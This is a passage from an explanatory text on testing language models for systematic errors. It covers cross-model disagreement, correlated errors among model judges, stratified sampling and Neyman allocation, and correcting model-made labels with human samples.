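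The test also assumes that the changed detail should make no difference. This assumption is easier to defend for race than for housing, since a doctor may have good reasons to admit a patient who has nowhere to recover. The published study addresses this by comparing the differences with clinical guidelines, which did not support differences of that size.

Omar and colleagues say they ran each version of a case once per model in the earlier study. Averages over hundreds of cases can show a pattern across a group, but a changed answer in one case could be ordinary variation between runs. To find individual stable errors, a tester would have to run both versions several times. Prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

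### Results that depend on the choice of models

Omar and colleagues could count answers directly because the models chose from fixed options. With free text, someone has to decide whether two answers recommend the same thing, and researchers often use another model for this. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* how much the results can depend on the judging model. They generated questions that mental health patients might ask, varied the patient's gender, race and writing style, and collected about 29,000 answers from three small models. Three judge models then labelled each answer by whether it advised managing the symptoms at home, seeing a doctor, or getting tests or a specialist.

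The judges agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.118. The Llama and OLMo judges gave the same label for home management in only 31% of cases. For tests and specialists they agreed in 98% of cases, but kappa was still 0 because nearly all the labels were "no" and they disagreed on the exceptions.

Two judges' labels for the same answers gave opposite results, both statistically significant. According to the OLMo judge's labels, Llama's answers recommended a doctor's visit more often when the patient's message lacked detail than when it was detailed, while the Qwen judge's labels showed them doing so less often. The treatment labels did not differ significantly by gender or race.

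This doesn't contradict the findings on emergency cases, since Liu and colleagues used other models, other questions and free-text answers. They also removed pairs of answers that were too similar, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often a swap leaves the advice unchanged. Their judges were models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and stronger ones might agree more. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree, especially where no reference answers exist.

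## Checks that compare several models

Rewording a question doesn't expose an error that a model makes in every wording. A second model has different weights and at least partly different training, so its answers can reveal errors that rerunning the first model can't. For example, when asked whether Montreal or London is farther north, one model might always answer Montreal and another always London. Each is consistent, but one of them must have a stable error. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it misses errors that both models share.

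### Detecting stable errors with a second model

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models disagree more when a self-consistent answer is wrong. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity in meaning among a model's own sampled answers, and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. The extra disagreement between models is

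$$\bar{s}_{\text{own}} - \bar{s}_{\text{other}}$$

A model that always gives the same answer has $\bar{s}_{\text{own}} = 1$. If its answer has an average similarity of 0.3 to the other models' answers, the gap is 0.7.

The experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, on ten datasets. Among the 5% of answers that a model gave most consistently, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Adding the gap to the usual measure of disagreement within one model raised the average AUROC on every dataset. The largest gain was 0.15, on questions that require facts from several documents. This required no extra samples, because the experiments used two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one.

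The method works best when a question has one right answer that all models phrase alike. Models' summaries can differ because many versions are acceptable. The gain was also small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but the gain would also be small if the models shared the same misconceptions.

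The second model doesn't have to write an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let it read the first model's answer and measure how improbable it finds the text. If $p_v(y_t)$ is the probability that the second model gives to token $t$ of the answer, given the question and the preceding tokens, its surprise over $T$ tokens is

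$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t)\right)$$

Llama 3 8B, for example, answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The correct year is 1941, and the low probability that Qwen2.5 7B gave to 1942 flagged the error. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the second model's probability for the first model's answer had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Pairs with a much stronger second model did no better on MMLU than evenly matched pairs. On TriviaQA, however, the first model's own probabilities sometimes detected errors better. The measure needs no labelled answers, unlike the cross-model probe that Tan and colleagues trained.

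### How shared errors reduce the benefit

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a paper from November 2026 by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), splits the risk that two models make the same mistake into two parts. If the models are wrong at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong at the rate

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

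The first term is the overlap expected by chance if errors are independent, and the second is the additional overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the total can range from 0.5% if errors are independent to 5% if the first model makes every error the second makes.

In an invented example, two models each answer 1,000 yes/no questions and get 100 wrong. When both get the same question wrong, they always give the same answer, because each question has only one wrong answer.

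| Correlation | Both wrong | Disagreements | First model's errors among them | Error rate where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 90 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 | 72 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 108 | 54 | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 72 | 36 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second model exposes only about half of the first model's errors. At a correlation of 1, agreement is no evidence that an answer is correct, because the error rate where the models agree is the same as for one model alone.

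### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm, and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Models would agree by chance less often on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

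| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but accuracy mattered more on Helm. The researchers' regression predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Some of this may come from faulty reference answers, which make accurate models appear to share errors. The chance level also assumes that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is rarely true. The reason makes no difference to a tester without reference answers, because the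 two models agree either way.

Shared errors also distort grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model as the judge, with its answers in place of the reference answers. Models less accurate than the judge got inflated scores because the judge marked their matching mistakes as correct. Models more accurate than the judge lost points for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

### Voting across models

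When models share errors, a majority vote can score lower than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

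Correlated errors are only part of the reason. The vote also gave the weakest model, with an accuracy of 0.577, the same weight as the strongest. It still beat 11 of the 15 models, and its accuracy was about ten percentage points above their average of 0.746. Voting might therefore help a user who doesn't know which model is best, since finding out requires reference answers.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know nearly all the answers.

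When many models miss the listed answer, the question itself may need checking. All 15 models failed the same five questions, but one of these depended on a document that the models had not received, and the researchers classed another as ambiguous. A further question, which only one model got "right", had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Panels of model judges

Developers also use panels of models to judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common label among 100 people.

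Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors into a number of independent votes, using the formula that Bay and Yearick apply to repeated runs of one model. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1+8\times0.391)$, or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to 1.95 votes, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 2.6.

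The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best judge was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that if the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of such labels would have been wrong.

The errors were also concentrated in one kind of answer. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of their labels were "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. This looks like a systematic error that the whole panel shared.

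People also disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far from nine.

Errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different developers. Judges from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 percentage points. When the judges wrote out their reasoning first, their errors became more correlated, and the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.94. Althoubi found that wrong answers within single models also matched more often with reasoning on.

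### Questions that every model gets wrong

An average correlation between pairs can't show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong. In the first case, model A misses questions 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4. The second case is the same except that C misses 2 and 3. Any two models share exactly one error in both cases, but all three miss the same question only in the first case.

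Chen (2026) proves this point in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures the missing quantity, $\beta$, which is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any vote or other method that returns one of the models' own answers can be right on at most $1-\beta$ of the questions. Chen tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

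| Questions | All models wrong | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (67 models) | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Hard programming problems (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| GPQA Diamond, without the options | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted a $\beta$ of 2.1%, less than half the observed rate. On the same 79 GPQA questions, removing the answer options raised the number that every model missed from none to ten. With dozens of models and only four options, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. However, a panel of five models graded the free answers, and Kohli's results suggest that such graders can share mistakes.

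Combining different models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared votes by three different models of similar accuracy with votes by three samples from the best model, and the mixed group did better by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen combined models without regard to their accuracy, the vote usually did worse than the best model in the group.

### Why Tan and colleagues found little overlap

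These results seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding of a 9.6% overlap between stable errors because the two figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues started from all of Qwen2.5 14B's stable errors, including those on questions that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong.

Suppose one model makes 100 stable errors. A second model answers 80 of those questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 10 of the other 20. The overlap is 10% as a share of the first model's errors and 50% as a share of the questions both models got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues also report agreement as a share of the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. By that measure, agreement falls to about 24% on both leaderboards for typical pairs of models from different companies.

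Two other differences lower the 9.6% further. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which two models can get wrong in many different ways, while a four-option question has only three wrong answers. They also required both models to repeat the error across runs, whereas the leaderboards store only one answer per question.

Agreement on errors rises with accuracy, so two strong models from 2026 may share more errors than Tan and colleagues' unequal pair from 2024. Ding's check of gpt-4.1 against the smaller Claude models and the Colombian results suggest the same, but both used multiple-choice questions. Chen's free-answer test included newer models, but it counted any wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the models gave the same wrong answer. We still don't know how much current models' stable errors overlap on open questions.

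### Accuracy matters more than a different developer

Gorbett and colleagues also tested what reduces shared errors. They asked 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, whether each of a fixed set of claims was true. For each pair of models, they measured the share of false claims that both accepted. They determined each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to "Yes" and from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on its hidden states. The models answered "Yes" too often, so the researchers raised the probability needed to count a claim as accepted until the first method accepted as many claims as the probe did.

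| | "Yes" probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Additional overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False claims that both models accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a tester would learn much more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who developed the models.

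Measuring how often two models share an error normally requires reference answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to get a minimum without them. They give both models two claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the false one. Suppose this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, and on 4 others both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The rate of shared error is then 10%, and the check shows that it is at least 6%.

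The remaining 4% look exactly like correct answers. Two models that both treat cold cities as northern ones would accept "Montreal is north of London" and reject "London is north of Montreal", so this check would miss their error. With the threshold adjusted, the check found 30% to 78% of the errors that models shared in their answers, depending on the dataset. It also requires correctly built pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that rightly accept them will appear to share an error.

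### Choosing which inputs to label

Disagreement between models is most useful for deciding which inputs to check by hand. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a migration project in which a wrong translation had passed the acceptance checks. The developers found the error when they tried a second model to save money and its output differed on one unit. They now store every model's result for every unit, so they can look up disagreements without rerunning anything. *Beyond Leaderboards* treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness, because models share training data and defaults.

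In the table of yes/no questions above, the first model is wrong on half of the questions where the two models disagree, at any correlation below 1. It is wrong on one in ten questions overall, so a reviewer can expect to find more of its errors by checking disagreements than by checking the same number of random questions. But the disagreements are not a random sample, so estimating the model's overall error rate also requires labels for some of the questions on which the models agree.

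Those labels matter most for rare kinds of input. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, 15 runs of one model flagged none of its 30 stable errors, all of which were among the 50 rare inputs. Suppose a second model makes 12 of the same errors and answers everything else correctly. Comparing the two models' majority answers flags only the other 18 errors, all on rare inputs, which could lead the tester to notice the subgroup.

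The models still agree on 982 inputs, and only 12 of those answers (1.2%) are wrong. All 12 errors are among the 32 rare inputs on which the models agree, so the error rate there is 37.5%. A reviewer who checked 100 of the 982 answers at random would find at most one error about two times in three, while one who checked 20 of the 32 rare ones would find seven or eight on average.

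## Testing known subgroups separately

A tester can concentrate on rare inputs only after recognising them as a distinct group. Testers often know the groups in advance, because users write in several languages, ask about several topics or describe different kinds of people. The most direct way to look for systematic errors is then to test each subgroup separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The tester compares the model's answers with reference answers instead of with one another, so an error that repeats across runs counts like any other wrong answer.

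The tester divides the inputs into subgroups, or strata. Each input must belong to exactly one stratum, and a person or program must be able to tell which one from the input alone. The tester then draws a random sample from each stratum, runs the model on it, scores the answers against reference answers and reports each stratum's error rate with an uncertainty interval. Weighting these rates by each stratum's share of all inputs gives the overall error rate.

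The inputs have to be divided into subgroups before the answers are scored. Someone who starts from a list of wrong answers will notice whatever they happen to have in common, and a group defined by that feature will have a high error rate even if the pattern arose by chance.

One run per input is enough to estimate the error rates. To learn which errors are stable, the tester can rerun the model on the inputs it got wrong, which requires no new reference answers.

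### From subgroup rates to an overall rate

Let $W_h$ be the share of all inputs that belong to stratum $h$, and $\hat{e}_h$ the error rate among the $n_h$ sampled inputs from that stratum. The stratified estimate of the overall error rate is

$$\hat{e} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{e}_h$$

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give its variance for tests of this kind. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ inputs and $S_h^2$ is the variance of their scores (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), then

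$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{e}) = \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{S_h^2}{n_h}\left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)$$

For an error rate $e_h$, $S_h^2$ is approximately $e_h(1-e_h)$. The last factor is 0 when the tester has scored every input in the stratum, and close to 1 when the sample is a tiny part of the stratum. The formula includes only variance within strata. Differences in error rate between strata add no uncertainty, because the tester has fixed how many inputs come from each.

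The weights matter whenever the sample doesn't match how often each kind of input occurs. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the model was wrong on 2% of the common kind and 60% of the rare kind. A tester who scores 100 answers of each kind will find about 62 errors in 200 answers, or 31%. Weighted by how common each kind is, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. But a user who asks the rare kind of question half the time can expect an error rate of 31%.

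Published rankings of models also depend on such weights. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. About 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI, and the ranking changed from topic to topic. They built an interface that lets users choose the topics and set the weights themselves. They divided the prompts into 400 clusters. With more clusters, each would have been more specific but would have contained fewer prompts and had a wider interval.

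### How many labels a rare subgroup needs

Suppose that inputs arrive in a long stream with the same proportions as in the example, 5% of them rare, and that the tester can afford 200 labels. A label here is one answer that someone has scored. The 95% margin of error for a subgroup's error rate is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e_h(1-e_h)}{n_h}}$$

A random sample of 200 inputs contains about ten rare ones, and 6% of such samples contain five or fewer. With ten labeled inputs, the tester can estimate an error rate of 60% only to within about 30 percentage points either way. Labeling 100 rare inputs narrows the margin to about 10 points.

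This formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0. For two errors in 100 answers, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids impossible values. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat{e}_h + \frac{z^2}{2n_h} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}_h(1-\hat{e}_h)}{n_h} + \frac{z^2}{4n_h^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n_h}}$$

Two errors in 100 answers then give an interval of 0.6% to 7.0% for the error rate. Six errors in 10 answers give 31% to 83%, and 60 in 100 give 50% to 69%. A subgroup with no errors in 100 answers could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

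Random sampling may miss smaller subgroups. If a subgroup makes up 0.1% of the stream, the chance that $n$ random inputs include at least one member is $1 - 0.999^n$, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 inputs. Collecting 100 members takes about 100,000 inputs. A tester who has listed the subgroup in advance can use a program to find its members in the stream and then score only 100 answers. Without the list, someone would have to score thousands of answers to be confident of seeing a single case.

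### The best design for the average

For a fixed number of labels, a rule called Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall error rate. Jerzy Neyman published it in 1934. It takes more labels from strata that are large or whose scores vary a lot:

$$n_h \propto W_h S_h$$

The standard deviation $S_h$ is 0.14 for the common kind and 0.49 for the rare kind. Multiplying each by its share gives 0.133 and 0.0245, so the rare kind gets 16% of the labels, or 31 of 200. The next table compares the 95% margins of four designs, in ± percentage points.

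| Design | Common labels | Rare labels | Overall rate | Common rate | Rare rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 190 | about 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Proportional strata | 190 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 30 |
| Neyman allocation | 169 | 31 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 17 |
| Equal strata | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 10 |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall rate but leaves a margin of error of 17 points on the rare kind. Labeling equal numbers of each kind reduces that margin to 10 points and widens the overall margin by only half a point. The overall rate is still more precise than one from a random sample. A tester looking for failing subgroups should therefore set a minimum number of labels for each, whatever its share of the inputs.

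### Estimating where the scores vary

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviations, which the tester doesn't know before scoring any answers. Estimates from a small pilot sample can be misleading. If the tester first scores answers to ten common inputs from the example, there is an 82% chance that all ten are right. The estimated standard deviation for common inputs is then 0, and using that estimate without adjustment assigns every remaining label to the rare kind. The estimated overall error rate comes out near 3% instead of 4.9%, because it leaves out all errors on common inputs.

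Morikawa and colleagues found that two simple rules of this type could increase the squared error more than tenfold when the pilot was small. Their own method chooses one label at a time. An additional label in stratum $h$ reduces the variance in proportion to

$$\frac{N_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h(n_h+1)}$$

and the method replaces the unknown $S_h^2$ with a random draw from a distribution of plausible values. The distribution is wide while a stratum has few labels, so the stratum keeps getting chances. In a test on real online comments, the method's squared error was 7–14% lower than with equal allocation.

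Testers can also use an automatic judge to guess the variance. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 19 question-answering systems. People had already checked whether the cited sources supported 1,000 answers from each system, so the researchers could simulate a tester who sees only 250 of those judgements. They sorted the answers into ten strata by the automatic judge's score, then compared proportional allocation with an allocation that took fewer labels from strata where the judge was confident.

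The second allocation lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. In that system's highest stratum, the judge rated the answers as almost certain to be supported by the sources, but people found only 77% of them supported. A tester needs people to check answers like these, which a judge accepts with unjustified confidence, but the allocation cut the stratum's labels from 25 to five. This increased the stratum's contribution to the squared error more than sixfold.

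Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within strata. More strata don't always help. In one dataset, spreading 100 labels over 40 strata left 30 strata with only two labels each, and using fewer strata gave a more precise result.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a more favourable result for estimated variances, using a small Qwen model to plan the testing of a larger one on exam questions. Compared with random sampling, equal and proportional allocation each reduced squared error by about 9%, and allocation by estimated variance reduced it by about 16%. All these gains are in estimating the overall average, so each subgroup still needs a minimum number of labels.

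### When a model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a language model to label data instead. This is risky when the model's mistakes differ between the groups the researchers want to compare. In a hypothetical example, a model labels 1,000 comments from each of two groups as toxic or harmless.

| | Really toxic | Labelled toxic by the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
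| Group A | 300 | 400 | 90% |
| Group B | 300 | 200 | 90% |
| Both groups | 600 | 600 | 90% |

The model finds every toxic comment in group A but also flags 100 harmless ones, and it misses 100 toxic comments in group B. These errors cancel out, so the overall rate of toxic comments is correct, and accuracy is the same in both groups. But group A appears to write twice as many toxic comments as group B.

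*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's errors can cancel out overall but still bias a comparison between groups. If the errors average $+\delta/2$ in one group and $-\delta/2$ in an equally large second group, the difference between the groups shifts by $\delta$. The paper also cites a simulation in which labels with 90% accuracy biased an estimate by about 30%, and the estimate's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

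Switching to another model may produce a different wrong conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of a model that searches patient records for a drug's side effects. If it misses side effects more often in treated patients than in the comparison group, the drug will look safer than it is. Another model may make the opposite mistake. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that even 95% accuracy offers no protection if errors are related to the variables under study.

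In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model-made labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and for half with the smallest. Group-dependent errors explain only some of these cases, since random mislabelling can also hide a real difference. Missed differences were more common than false ones.

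### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many model-made labels with a few human ones. The model labels all $N$ texts, and people label a random sample of $n$. If $f(x)$ is the model's label for text $x$ and $y$ the human label, the estimated average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - f(x_j)\big)$$

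The first term is the average of the model's labels, and the second, called the rectifier, estimates how far off that average is. If people label 100 comments from group A and find 30 toxic, while the model flagged 40 of the same 100, the rectifier is −10 points and lowers the estimate from 40% to 30%.

The model's labels still make the result more precise. With 100 human labels alone, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way. The correction reduces it to about 6 points because the differences between human and model labels vary less than the human labels do.

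Each group needs its own correction. In group B, the rectifier would be +10 points. A single rectifier computed from both groups would be about zero and leave the false 20-point difference unchanged.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, developed a version with a separate correction for each stratum. It also multiplies the model's labels by a weight $\lambda_h$. When the model has labelled far more texts than people have, the best weight is approximately

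$$\lambda_h = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

within the stratum. If the model's labels are unrelated to the human ones, the weight is 0 and only the human labels count. In a test on summaries in several languages, 300 human ratings gave about as precise an average as 600 would have given without the model. There was no gain over the unstratified version in a simulation where the model was equally good in both strata.

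*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise finds that human review can be reduced most when a model predicts human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in another, because people can then review fewer cases where it predicts well. But part of the gain comes from stratification itself. After Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted answers into ten strata by the judge's score, even the best linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

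Baumann and colleagues also tested corrections of this type, which reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives at around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. A tester who wants to know whether one subgroup fails may therefore find it simpler to use 100 human labels from that subgroup.

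### Sending human labels to where the model errs

Some questions have no single reference answer. For example, people of different ages may disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and a researcher may want to know the average rating in each age group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, March 2026) introduces Perspective-Driven Inference, a method for estimating these averages that collects more human ratings from the groups whose ratings the model predicts badly.

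The experiments had a budget of 200 human ratings out of about 1,000. The first 100 were chosen at random. A small machine-learning program was then trained to predict the squared difference between the model's rating and a person's rating from facts such as the person's age and education. In three further batches, people with a higher predicted error were more likely to be selected. Each rating was weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection so that this would not distort the results. The final step was to compute a prediction-powered estimate for each group.

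The table compares this with the same kind of estimate from a purely random sample, averaged over 20 trials. Each cell gives two errors in percentage points, the first for random sampling and the second for Perspective-Driven Inference.

| Task and hardest group | Ratings from that group | Error for that group | Average error over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, people aged 50 or over | 9.2 → 12.2 | 13.6 → 11.2 | 6.4 → 7.1 |
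| Offensiveness, people aged 50 or over | 21.6 → 25.8 | 5.6 → 5.2 | 3.9 → 6.0 |
| Sarcasm, Black evaluators | 22.9 → 31.7 | 8.7 → 8.2 | 8.6 → 9.5 |

The estimates improved for the hardest group in all three tasks but became worse on average. Two of the three improvements were only about half a point, which is weak evidence after 20 trials. The advantage over relying on a model alone was large only for offensiveness, where GPT-5.2's own ratings were off by 25 to 28 points for people aged 50 or over. Telling the model to answer as a person of the given age, gender and education didn't help, and its error was 28 points. For the hardest groups in the other two tasks, a model given only the task and the text came within half a point of Perspective-Driven Inference.

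### Do errors differ between groups of people?

Perspective-Driven Inference can help only if the model's error depends on the group. Mehrotra and colleagues checked this using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on three more datasets, covering irony, sarcasm and hate speech. They counted an error when the model's label differed from an individual person's label. None of their 21 tests for differences between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The smallest p-value was 0.031, and the corrected threshold was about 0.002.

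The largest gap was in the sarcasm data, the source of the last row in the table. With a few examples in the prompt, the model's error rate was 38% for Black evaluators and between 23% and 30% for the other ethnic groups. The 38% figure comes from 117 ratings and has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. A researcher would need about 340 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 28% and 38% in a single test at the 5% level.

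Mehrotra and colleagues suggest using the first 100 random ratings to check whether error varies before choosing the method. But in the sarcasm data, only about 12 of those 100 would come from Black evaluators, far too few to detect a gap of 10 points.

A larger study found no general demographic pattern. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared about 75,000 labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual people. The models agreed somewhat more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. For every group, the estimated probability of agreement was between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among annotators about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than any demographic factor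 did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that underrepresenting particular groups isn't a substantial concern when models label data. Their evidence supports this for gender, education and a division into white and non-white annotators. They did not examine age, the dimension with the largest errors in Mehrotra and colleagues' main experiments, although both studies used the same collections of politeness and offensiveness ratings. Broad categories can also hide a difference. Combining the Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity evaluators in the sarcasm data into one group would give an error rate of about 33% and shrink the gap to white evaluators from 10 points to 5.

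### Biased reference answers and unlisted subgroups

Testing subgroups separately assumes that the reference answers are correct. If the people who labelled a set of comments marked harmless African American English as toxic, a model that copied their labels would have a low measured error rate on that subgroup, and a fairer model would have a higher one. More labels from the same source would make these error rates more precise without correcting them. A counterfactual swap between dialects might reveal the bias, since it doesn't depend on those labels.

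The method also can't reveal a subgroup that nobody listed. Suppose the tester in the 1,000-input example divides the inputs by language, and 5% of the inputs in every language are of the rare kind. Each language then has an error rate of 4.9%, so the results by language don't reveal the problem.

A tester who lists the right properties may still miss a failure that depends on a combination of them. Gemini's failures on the harvest problem, for example, depended on the pair 35 × 43. With 16 votes per problem, a tester who looked at all fields of 35 square yards together would have found a failure rate below 1%. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four properties with three values each make 81 subgroups, which would require 8,100 labels at 100 per subgroup.

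## Algorithms that search for unknown failing subgroups

A program can search scored answers for a failing subgroup that nobody has identified. Much of this work began in medical imaging, where labels are often coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours, and a model can do well on lung cancer overall but badly on one kind of tumour. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this hidden stratification and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

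*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known model that recognised collapsed lungs much less reliably in X-rays without a chest drain. Drains are the common treatment, so the patients without one most need the diagnosis. Breaking the results down by age or sex would probably not have revealed the problem.

### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task formally. The algorithm receives a trained model $h$ and $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the reference answer to input $x_i$. It returns a set of slicing functions, each of which gives 1 for the examples in its slice and 0 for all others. A slice $S$ counts as failing if its lift, the error rate inside minus the error rate outside, is above a threshold $\epsilon$:

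$$P\big(h(x) \neq y \mid x \in S\big) - P\big(h(x) \neq y \mid x \notin S\big) > \epsilon$$

In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, the rare kind has a lift of 60% − 2%, or 58 percentage points.

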